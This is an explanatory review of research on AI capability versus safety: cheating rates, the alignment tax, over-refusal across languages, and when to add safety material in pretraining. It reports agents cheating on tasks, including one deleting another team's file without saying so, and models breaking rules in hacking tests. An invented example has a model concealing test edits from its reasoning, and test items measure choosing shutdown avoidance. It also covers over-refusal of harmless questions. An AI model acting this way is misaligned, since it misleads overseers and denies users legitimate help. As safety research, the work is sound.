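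*LPS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, found that computer-use agents that are better at following instructions tend to be safer. The trend was clearest among proprietary models, and the researchers suggest safety training as one likely reason, so capability may explain only part of it. They also excluded runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so the result covers only how safely agents work when they get far enough to be judged.

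### Cheating rates and capability rankings

Safety researchers now pay much more attention to cheating than they did in 2024. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of them. An agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. These are some of the rates:

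| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

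Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, but it could explain some of the smaller gaps. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Sol's or Gemini 4 Neon's.

Comparing these rates with an independent capability ranking would show little if the ranking covered only a few of the models. Even if cheating had nothing to do with capability, the least capable of three models would have a one-in-three chance of cheating the most, so that result would be weak evidence that more capable models cheat less.

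Ranking all 20 models in the tracker would be of limited help. Even with 20 independent models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.44 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level (author's calculation). These 20 are also far from independent, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. Those seven results may mostly reflect how two companies train their models.

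Other small samples show how unstable such correlations can be. *Safety, or Just Capability?* first found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and safety from misalignment across 21 models. The correlation was 0.54 in a batch of six newer models, 0.01 in a further 13, and −0.16 across all 40. Ulurmak and Kurban compiled public data on ten models. In their data, the correlation between capability and resistance to 100 repeated attacks is about 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.75 (author's calculation). Ulurmak and Kurban rightly call the relationship indeterminate, especially as only two of the ten figures for repeated attacks came directly from published results.

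Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences between companies. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and all the Gemini 4 models, with rates between 8.0% and 19.5%, cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. This could mean that capability reduces cheating, or equally that developers noticed the problem and trained their later models to avoid it.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests in which models had to hack into simulated systems while following set rules. Every model sometimes tried to break the rules, but there was no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it did so. AISI concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, strongly affect how much a model cheats. That fits Gray Swan's results, though neither set of tests checked this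 by varying the training.

A low cheating rate also doesn't mean that a model is safe in other ways. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant in Gray Swan's tests of attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. A company that chose its model by cheating rate alone would pick a different developer from one that worried mainly about these attacks.

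Cheating can also inflate capability scores. A model that finds the answer key may appear to have solved the problem, and evaluators who miss the cheating will rate the model as more capable than it is. This could create a false correlation between capability and cheating. AISI's staff review test records by hand to prevent this, but automated leaderboards may lack the same protection.

Even a reliable fall in the cheating rate wouldn't guarantee less harm. AISI points out that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage. If a new model cheated half as often as the old one but did three times as much damage each time, the total damage over the same number of tasks would rise by half.

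## What safety training costs a single model

Testing one model before and after safety training removes most of the differences in developer, data and budget that complicate comparisons between models. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* defines the alignment tax this way:

$$\text{tax} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\Phi$ for its score on a set of capability tests. This covers lost performance and leaves out money and time. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a method for making reasoning models safer, uses the same subtraction for reasoning tests and counts the tax as zero if the score stays level or rises.

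The subtraction attributes the whole change to safety training, although almost any further training can affect a model's abilities. Training on a thousand recipes might lower its mathematics score too. A stricter comparison would train a second copy of the model on the same amount of harmless material. The subtraction also covers only the skills that $\Phi$ tests, so the measured tax can be zero even when the model has lost something valuable.

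### From InstructGPT to model merging

According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Askell and colleagues were the first to study the alignment tax, in 2021. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that human judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including answering questions about a passage and translating French into English. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning considerably reduced these losses.

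Bai and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, trained models of many sizes to be helpful and harmless. The small models did worse on a wide range of tests, while the largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, got better at answering questions without worked examples. This raised the hope that the loss in capability would disappear as models grew. But both studies trained for helpfulness and safety together, so learning to follow instructions could have produced the gains and hidden a loss from the safety training.

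Lin and colleagues (2024) compared ways of reducing the alignment tax. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, reinforcement learning from human feedback had weakened translation, reading comprehension and general question answering, and the best remedy, averaging the parameters from before and after the training (model merging), still left some loss.

Merging also undoes some of the safety gain. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, after ordinary safety training. The merged model kept 48% of the improvement on StrongREJECT, a test of refusing harmful requests, while 37% of the loss in following instructions and 46% of the loss on reworded language questions remained (author's calculation). So merging mostly moved the model about halfway back to where it started, with a slight net benefit.

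### Larger losses in reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger losses. Its main model was s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model that other researchers had trained further on long worked solutions. Huang and colleagues trained copies of it on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful questions, going through the examples five times. One copy learned from direct refusals, each preceded by the same short passage of reasoning. Another learned from SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning before each refusal.

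They tested reasoning on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and on PhD-level science questions (GPQA). To test safety, they asked 1,000 new harmful questions and had another model judge the answers. All figures are percentages:

| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average reasoning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
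| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B plus direct refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B plus SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on direct refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered reasoning scores by 31 points, more than the 23 points that reasoning training had added. The model then scored worse than the original chat model on all three tests. Training on SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered reasoning scores by 7 points. The resulting model reasoned better than the chat model but was less safe.

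The size of the SafeChain loss is uncertain because it amounts to 3 of the 30 AIME problems, 14 of the 198 GPQA questions and 21 of the 500 MATH problems (author's calculation). The losses from direct refusals on the same tests were 8, 46 and 214 questions, far too many to be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other reasoning models built from the same chat model, testing reasoning only on GPQA. Training on direct refusals again lowered each model's reasoning score by about 15 points and reduced harmful answers to 6.3% or less. SafeChain lowered the score of DeepSeek's model by only 1 point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered the score of the other model, LIMO, by 8 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Because LIMO lost reasoning ability without becoming safer, this was bad training for that model rather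 than a trade-off.

DeepSeek's model may have lost so little capability because SafeChain's reasoning came from a closely related DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on familiar-looking text disturbs a model less. If so, part of the loss comes from learning an unfamiliar style. Similarly, a model trained on direct refusals sees the same few words of reasoning 5,000 times and may learn to think less about everything. Training another copy on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would separate the effect of short reasoning from that of refusing. Short reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 2026 paper on reducing the safety tax cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance of safety and capability.

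Huang and colleagues' experiment shows that a developer can lose a great deal of capability through careless safety training. It doesn't establish their broader conclusion that there seems to be an "unavoidable trade-off" when safety training follows reasoning training. They tried only two datasets and one training recipe, with no mathematics or science mixed in to maintain those skills. Jiang and colleagues (2025), who created SafeChain, had reported that it improved some reasoning scores.

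### How a safety update disturbs other skills

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses projection to remove the part of each safety training step that overlaps with other skills. A small example shows how much of the safety gain this loses.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. Safety rises fastest in the direction $g = (3, 4)$, and moving in the direction $u = (1, 0)$ damages arithmetic. Projection subtracts the part of $g$ that lies along $u$:

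$$g' = g - (g \cdot u)\,u = (3,4) - 3\,(1,0) = (0,4).$$

A small step of size $\eta$ along the original direction improves safety by about $\eta\,(g \cdot g) = 25\eta$. A step of the same size along the projected direction improves safety by about $\eta\,(g \cdot g') = 16\eta$ and, to a first approximation, does not change arithmetic performance. The developer therefore keeps 16/25, or 64%, of the safety gain. If the overlap were larger, as with $g = (4, 3)$, the developer would keep only 9/25.

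Any curvature in the arithmetic score still causes a loss that grows with the square of the step length, so a step ten times as long causes about a hundred times as much of this loss. Projection also removes helpful overlap. If moving along $u$ improved arithmetic, the original step would have raised both scores, but projection would have discarded the arithmetic gain. Projection therefore prevents accumulation in the protected skills as well as trade-offs.

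A real model has billions of parameters, and nobody knows every direction that matters for its skills. The paper estimates two of these directions, one from examples of helpful answers and one from examples of truthful answers, and updates the estimates during training.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect a model's internal calculations instead. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$. Niu and colleagues run 1,000 samples of common-sense, mathematics and programming text through the model and collect the inputs to each layer in a matrix $K$. They then allow only changes $\Delta$ for which $\Delta K = 0$, so that

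$$(W + \Delta)K = WK.$$

If this held exactly in every layer, the model would process the sampled text as before, no matter how large the change. In practice, the samples use almost every direction at least a little, so the method also permits changes in directions they use very little. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it covers only the sampled text, while users care about the model's skills in general.

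### Do the remedies remove the tax?

These results for Qwen2.5-7B, from *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, show what projection recovered. Higher is better in every row:

| Test | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 44.8 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 |
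| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Reworded language questions (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 69.5 | 69.7 |

Projection kept most of the safety gain and restored instruction-following and factual accuracy, which its two reference datasets cover. It restored almost none of the 8 points lost on AdvGLUE, which the datasets don't cover. In a different training setup, when the researchers protected only helpfulness, factual accuracy stayed low until they added the truthfulness data. These results suggest that projection mainly protects the skills its users think to include, although in some other setups it recovered part or all of the AdvGLUE loss.

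The paper's headline figure is the "average gain" over the original model, meaning the average percentage change across ten tests. On Qwen2.5-7B, after two stages of safety training, projection raised it from 33.98% to 42.74%. A test with a very low starting score can dominate this average. SimpleQA accuracy was 0.53% without projection and 3.03% with it, and this difference accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement (author's calculation). The paper recommends looking at the separate scores.

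Projection also requires more computing. In the paper's comparison, it increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while mixing in general data increased it to over four hours. Both remedies recovered some of the lost performance.

Niu and colleagues report stronger results. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while general knowledge, mathematics and programming scores hardly changed. On Llama-3-8B, the rate fell from 7.5% to 0.2%. That model's largest capability loss was 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares answers to everyday instructions with those of a weaker model.

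Li and colleagues later ran Niu and colleagues' method alongside their own, SafeSteer, on four models. The table gives the average attack success rate on seven safety tests and the average score on five capability tests. (These averages come from the individual scores, and two differ slightly from the printed ones.)

| Model | Attack success: original | Null-space method | SafeSteer | Capability: original | Null-space method | SafeSteer |
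|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 71.7 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 68.9 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% | 5.4% | 4.1% | 63.8 | 63.2 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 63.6 | 63.1 | 63.2 |

In the rerun, the null-space method made three of the four models no safer on average, including the two on which Niu and colleagues had reported large improvements. This doesn't refute the original result, because the studies used different judges and testing details, and researchers may put less effort into tuning a rival's method than their own. But it does show why a low tax means little by itself, because a method that barely changes a model will preserve its capability without making it safer.

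SafeSteer did better, especially on the Qwen models, but AlpacaEval scores fell on all four models, by 0.9 to 2.0 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, a gain in school mathematics more than offset this drop in the capability average. Each drop is small enough to be chance, but together with the drop in Niu and colleagues' results, they are weak evidence that some of the remaining capability loss is in open-ended answers.

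Both methods still trade safety against capability at some settings. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general text samples from 500 to 2,000, capability improved and safety declined, because protecting more directions leaves fewer free for safety training. When Li and colleagues changed how SafeSteer calculates its penalty on Qwen2.5-7B, the reported attack success rate fell from 1.48% to 0.21%, but average capability fell from 69.2 to 66.1. These methods may well allow better combinations of safety and capability than ordinary safety training, but developers would still have to choose how much of one to give up for the other.

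All the models in these three studies had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones. The studies' capability tests also consist mostly of questions a model would have no reason to refuse, so they can't detect worse performance on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Over-refusal and unequal costs across languages

Safety training can make a model mistake harmless requests for dangerous ones and refuse them, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Ordinary mathematics and programming tests don't measure this over-refusal. It can also inflate safety scores, since a model that refused every question about chemistry or weapons would do very well on a test made up only of harmful questions.

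In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured how safety training affects helpfulness in different languages. They asked four safety-trained models harmless questions that sound sensitive, then compared the answers with those from versions of the same models that had lost most of their tendency to refuse. Another model judged which answer was more helpful. The researchers define the safety cost in a language as how often the judge preferred the version less likely to refuse. At 50%, the judge favours neither version overall.

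| Model | English | Average of five other languages | Difference | Difference for answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | −5.9 |

(The other languages are Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The differences are in percentage points.)

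According to the paper's abstract, speakers of other languages "consistently" lose more than English speakers. That holds for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, but Llama-3.3 shows almost no difference and Qwen3 the opposite. Yoon and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 result to safety behaviour that often fails to engage outside English. Their own safety test does little to support this explanation, since Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of harmful prompts in English and an average of 7.0% in the other five languages.

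Calling the measure a cost is also a little misleading. Gemma-3's 17.5% in English means that the judge usually found the safety-trained version more helpful, and even at 36.8% that version won more often than it lost. Speakers of the other languages still got an advantage from it, but a smaller one. Part of that advantage may be an artefact, because removing a model's refusals can damage it in other ways. The altered versions scored 0.6 to 2.5 points lower than the originals on ordinary English tests.

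To check their method, Yoon and colleagues ran something close to the stricter comparison described earlier. They trained two copies of a raw 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, then added 20,000 ordinary multilingual examples for one copy and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. On harmless questions that sound sensitive, the judge preferred the copy without safety training 57.9% of the time in English, but 41.6% on average in four other languages. Safety training in English reduced helpfulness in English but not, on average, in the other four languages. This matches the result for the larger Qwen3 model, but it can't confirm the results for Gemma-3 or Qwen2.5, whose developers used other training data.

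Refusals explain only part of the loss in helpfulness. On the hardest of the three question sets, the differences between languages closely followed the differences in refusal rates. On the other two, refusal rates differed much less than the judge's preferences. When both versions answered, the judge most often chose based on how much practical detail an answer gave and how much of the question it covered. A developer who counts only refusals will miss cases where a model answers but says less than it could.

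Yoon and colleagues also tried 300 ordinary instructions that didn't sound sensitive. The extra penalty in other languages shrank from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and vanished for Qwen2.5. Most of the difference therefore appeared on questions near the border between harmless and harmful, which SafeSteer's seven safety tests and five capability tests don't target. SafeSteer's small measured loss in capability is good news for mathematics and programming, but it doesn't show how often the trained model will refuse a legitimate question from a nurse or a security researcher.

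### When only the safety score improves

An alignment tax is justified only if the model becomes safer, and a safety score can be misleading. Suppose a developer wants to discourage a model from taking shortcuts on its tasks, but accidentally applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning. In this invented case, the number of shortcuts the model discusses openly falls by 60%, while the share of all its shortcuts that it doesn't mention rises from 10% to a third.

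The penalty applies if the model writes down a plan to edit a program's tests and then carries it out. If it edits the tests without writing down the plan, it gets the same reward and no penalty. Training can therefore make the model's reasoning less informative without making its work more honest.

If the model took 100 shortcuts before the penalty, 90 were open and 10 unmentioned. On the same tasks afterwards, it takes 36 open and 18 unmentioned. The total falls by 46%, but unmentioned shortcuts rise by 80%. A developer who counted only open shortcuts would overestimate the improvement and miss the increase in the kind that is harder to catch. Checking the finished work for shortcuts, whatever the reasoning says, would reveal both kinds.

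## Experiments on when to add safety during pretraining

A developer could mix safety material into the pretraining text instead of leaving safety training until afterward. Several research teams have tested when to begin by training otherwise similar models with different starting points for the safety material.

In all of these experiments, the model learns general skills from beginning to end, so none of them strictly compares "safety first" with "capability first". With an early start, safety material accompanies that learning throughout, while with a late start, the model acquires most of its general skills before the safety material is added.

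### Four training schedules

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. Three of the models were trained only on safe text until safety material was added after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth was trained only on safe text throughout, which amounts to filtering out everything harmful.

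The safety material came from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, who had used it from the start of training. It had three parts:

- Rewritten text: a language model rewrote harmful web pages to keep the useful facts and explain what makes the rest dangerous.
- Refusals: the most harmful pages became conversations in which an assistant declines a request and gives its reasons.
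- Warning tags: a special marker appeared at random points in harmful text, so that the model learned to associate the marker with such text.

The tags allow a more cautious way of generating answers, called SafeBeam. It keeps ten candidate continuations going at once, checks how likely the model is to produce the warning tag next in each, and drops the half where the tag is most likely. Ordinary generation doesn't use the tags.

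Sam and colleagues tested the models straight after pretraining, again after instruction tuning (which included some refusal training), and once more after fine-tuning on school mathematics. The mathematics contained nothing harmful, but even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. They also attacked the instruction-tuned models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. The starting points that gave the safest models were:

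| Test | Ordinary generation | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The model that saw only safe text was the least safe of the four straight after pretraining.

The abstract of the first version, from January 2026, argued for adding safety early and reported that earlier starts generally gave more robust models. The table supports this for SafeBeam, except under the GCG attack. But with ordinary generation, starting at the very beginning was never clearly best. The February 2026 revision concluded that the best time to start depends on how people use the model, which fits the results better.

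Over-refusal also depended on the generation method. With ordinary generation, the models that started earlier complied slightly more often with harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused these requests slightly more often but gave more helpful answers when they did respond.

### Capability in the four models

The model that received safety material from the start of pretraining had the highest average score on seven capability benchmarks, at 37.2%. Models that first received it 20% and 60% of the way through scored 36.7% and 35.6%, and the model trained only on safe text scored 36.1%. If safety material displaced useful learning, the model that received it from the start should have scored lowest.

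Most of the gap between the 0% and 60% starts comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. It accounts for 6.9 of the 11.8 percentage points of difference summed over all seven benchmarks. The gap on the other six averages about 0.8 points (author's calculation).

An early start might improve factual knowledge because the rewritten pages keep facts that a filter would remove. If so, the model trained only on safe text should have scored lowest overall, but it scored half a point higher than the model with the 60% start. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Each model took about a week to train on 32 processors, and the error ranges on the safety results come from sampling answers five times, not from repeating the pretraining. The scores show no sign that early safety material reduces capability at this model size, but they are weak evidence that it improves capability.

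### Timing and amount

The main flaw in this design is that a later start also means less safety material. After the three starting points, 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens of training remain. Suppose that safety material makes up a tenth of the text from the starting point onwards (an invented share):

| Start | Tokens remaining | Safety tokens at a 10% share | Share needed to reach 60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
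| 0% | 600 billion | 60 billion | 10% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 48 billion | 12.5% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 24 billion | 25% |

The model that starts getting safety material at 0% of pretraining gets two and a half times as much of it as the one that starts at 60%. A fair test of timing needs to hold the total constant, and Sam and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of their paper that they hadn't.

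The amount of safety material could explain some of these results but not others. With ordinary generation, the 20% and 60% starts produced safer models than the 0% start straight after pretraining. Those models had seen less safety material, so a shortage of it can't explain why the 0% model did worse. The amount could explain why the 0% start was best with SafeBeam, because that model had trained the most on warning tags. The tags appear inside harmful passages, so it had also trained on the most harmful text, which may be why it did worse with ordinary generation, where the tags aren't used.

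Fixing the total doesn't isolate timing completely. If safety material makes up a share $s$ of the text between a starting point $b$ and an end point $e$, the total amount is

$$A = s\,(e - b).$$

A developer who starts adding safety material later but keeps the total the same has to increase its share of the training data or finish later. Increasing the share means the models differ in concentration as well as timing. If each model instead gets an identical block of material at a different time, the early model trains without any afterward, so the comparison also measures forgetting. Researchers have to choose which of these differences to accept.

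### The same reflections early or late

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept the total amount of safety data fixed and let its concentration vary. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for an AI assistant, and had another model annotate about a tenth of the pretraining documents with short first-person reflections that judge the preceding text by the constitution. Half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had marked as harmful and half from harmless ones. The method was meant to teach the model the character of a well-behaved assistant during pretraining, so that post-training only has to connect the assistant to that character.

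One model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another trained on the same reflections only in mid-training, at the end of the run. The second model had already trained once on the annotated documents without the reflections. In mid-training, those documents appeared again as context for the reflections, but the model was not trained to predict them a second time. Both models therefore learned from exactly the same text, although the second needed some extra compute.

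The team's preliminary results, from May 2026, favoured the early start. In tests with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the model trained with reflections from the first token had a mean attack success rate of 1.7% across five sets of attacks, 63% lower than an ordinary model's. The late start gave a somewhat higher rate, but the two confidence intervals overlapped. Much of the gap came from one set of persuasively worded requests.

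The full paper, from August 2026, doesn't bear out this advantage. It covers eight sets of attacks and adds a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the late start resisted attacks as well as the early one or slightly better. (The new attack success rates aren't comparable with the 1.7%, because they count an attack as successful if any of five answers is harmful.)

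The early start did better on values. Minder and colleagues used moral dilemmas in which one of the options is often risky. In one, an AI discovers that researchers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must choose between reporting the fraud and hiding it so that patients can keep getting the drug. Larger models with the early start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than those with the late start, and scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about following the constitution. In the smaller models, these advantages were only about 4 and 7 points, so they may grow with size, although two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend.

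Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training. At the end of pretraining, the early model chose risky options 2.8 points less often than an ordinary model. After both received the same post-training, the gap was 18.2 points. This looks like accumulation within safety, because early safety work made later safety work more effective, but it doesn't show that safety work makes capability easier to gain.

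The effect also depended on the post-training data. Minder and colleagues used the model that wrote the reflections to generate new post-training answers in a similar style. When they used ordinary answers to the same questions instead, most of the advantage of starting early disappeared on the dilemmas. A developer who added reflections to pretraining and then used a standard post-training recipe might gain very little on this measure.

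The result on values calls for caution for other reasons too. The researchers measured which option a model assigned a higher probability, not what it did when acting freely. The early-start model also did worse than the ordinary model on dilemmas about resisting human correction, which many safety researchers would count among the most important. The confidence intervals don't include variation between repeated training runs.

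Capability was broadly similar across the models. The larger models that received reflections in mid-training scored slightly lower, but the smaller ones didn't. Minder and colleagues say the difference could be due to chance.

### A late start with a tenth of the data

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested another kind of safety material, stories and articles about AI systems that behave well. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. They then asked each model to choose between two actions in situations where the misaligned option, such as avoiding shutdown, would be useful to an AI with almost any goal.

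Before post-training, an ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, equal to about 1% of the training text, reduced this to 9%. These documents described situations like those in the test, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions the researchers had written no documents for.

They also tried adding the documents only in the last 1% of training. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 15.2%, against 13.2% when the documents were added throughout. Timing and amount vary together here too, but the late start came close with only about a tenth as many documents. This is good news for a developer with a finished base model, because adding material at the end takes far less compute than pretraining again.

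The cost in capability was also larger for the early start. These are the scores after post-training, in per cent:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Easy science (ARC) | Physical common sense (PIQA) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53 | 85 | 66 | 49 |
| Documents throughout | 51 | 74 | 55 | 45 |
| Documents in mid-training | 47 | 83 | 58 | 47 |
| Documents in the last 1% | 47 | 83 | 63 | 47 |

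Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, which seems generous for the early start. It lost 11 points on each of two tests, and its 55% on PIQA is close to the 50% expected from guessing. They note that the early models were also trained on text in a different order, and that they lacked the resources to repeat the runs and measure chance variation.

The model with the earliest start had the highest capability in Sam and colleagues' experiment but the lowest here. Maini and colleagues, who used safety material from the start, report that attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.4% with no loss on general tasks. The three studies used different material and tests, so they don't directly contradict one another, but together they show no consistent effect of early safety material on capability.

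### Do early gains last longer?

The usual argument for starting early is that a model keeps what it learns early. Sam and colleagues' results after fine-tuning on mathematics partly support this, since the models that started safety training at 0% or 20% of pretraining retained their safety better than the one that started at 60%. But the 60% model had also received less safety material, which could have made its refusals weaker and easier to lose.

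Minder and colleagues, who held the amount fixed, got mixed results when they trained their finished models further on 60,000 chemistry examples. The models with the early start kept their lead on values, though every model got worse. The early start gave no clear protection to refusals. Attack success on plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across the models.

Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry training brought attack success back to about 2% in every model. A small amount of continued safety training therefore affected refusals much more than the timing of the first safety material. This result fits Ferdows and De Meyer's advice to keep enlarging the earlier layers better than it fits finishing safety first and moving on.

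Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested a method for training a model to check its own writing for safety. They inserted a label, safe or unsafe, after each passage of up to about 100 words in the pretraining text, and ended the document after an unsafe label. Post-training used the same format, so the model labels its answers as it writes them and stops when it labels a passage unsafe.

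They compared this with adding the verdicts only in post-training. Models trained either way kept the habit after harmless fine-tuning. When an attacker fine-tuned them on harmful examples, the model trained on verdicts only in post-training soon lost the habit, while the other mostly kept it. The model with verdicts in pretraining also recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for the other. But it was trained on far more verdicts, so this comparison, like Sam and colleagues', can't show whether the benefit came from starting earlier or from using more verdicts.

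Its resistance also depended on the developer controlling how the model was fine-tuned and prompted. In the main test, the developer mixed about 30 safety examples into the attacker's data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Without these measures, attack success after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7% to 79.5%, and after harmless fine-tuning it rose from 0% to 20.75%. A company can take both measures if customers fine-tune the model on its servers, but not if it publishes the model's parameters, because users can then train and run the model however they like.

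The same study tested the model that Maini and colleagues had released. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model's attack success rate exceeded 75%, or 60% with SafeBeam. Training on safety material from the first token therefore doesn't by itself make a model hard to corrupt.

### The dispute over filtering harmful text

A developer could also try to make a model safer by leaving harmful text out of pretraining. Researchers disagree about whether this works, partly because they filter different things.

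Filters for general toxicity remove text such as abuse, threats and descriptions of violence. The evidence for them is poor. Sam and colleagues found that a model trained only on safe text was less safe than models also trained on rewritten, refused and tagged material. Citing Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025), they suggest that a model without any knowledge of harmful content may be worse at recognising a request it should refuse. Minder and colleagues also found that their filtered model was more vulnerable to attacks than the models trained on reflections.

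Bad filters could be part of the problem. When Minder and colleagues had a stronger model recheck 975 documents that their classifier had put in the most harmful category, it confirmed only 2.7% and judged 61% harmless. The false alarms included source code and safety data sheets for chemicals. The filter therefore removed a good deal of ordinary text, and the model may still have been trained on harmful text that the classifier missed, so this experiment shows little about what an accurate filter would do.

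Other filters remove specific dangerous knowledge, such as the biology someone would need to make a weapon, so that the model can't answer even if an attacker gets past its refusals. Tice and colleagues cite O'Brien and colleagues (2025) among the evidence that rigorous filtering can leave a model deeply ignorant of a chosen technical topic. The two findings are compatible. A model needs some knowledge of insults to recognise and refuse a request for one, and even without that knowledge it can probably write one from its general command of language. But it can't supply a laboratory method that it never learned and can't work out.

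The last condition is a demanding one, as an artificial test in *Beyond Safe Data* shows. The researchers invented a world of drugs and health effects and trained small models on it from scratch. A model may say what a drug does, including its side effects, but must refuse to name a drug that causes a given harm. The filter removed every sentence that ran from a harm to its cause and kept those that ran from a drug to its effect. These are the results, where the first column of attacks supplies the opening of the model's answer:

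| Training text | Attack success, supplied opening | Attack success after harmless fine-tuning | Correct answers to safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden direction removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| All harmful effects removed | Near zero | Near zero | 53.9% |
| Forbidden direction removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

The first model could often work out the forbidden answer by reversing what it had learned. Removing all mention of harmful effects stopped this, but lowered the model's score on safe questions by almost 20 points. Some of the lost knowledge is knowledge a doctor would want. This is a clear trade-off between safety and capability, although the researchers designed the experiment's world to contain one. The model with verdicts avoided most of the trade-off by keeping the knowledge and learning when to stop. But an attacker who could train that habit away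 would still be able to get the knowledge, whereas the more thoroughly filtered model would contain much less of it.

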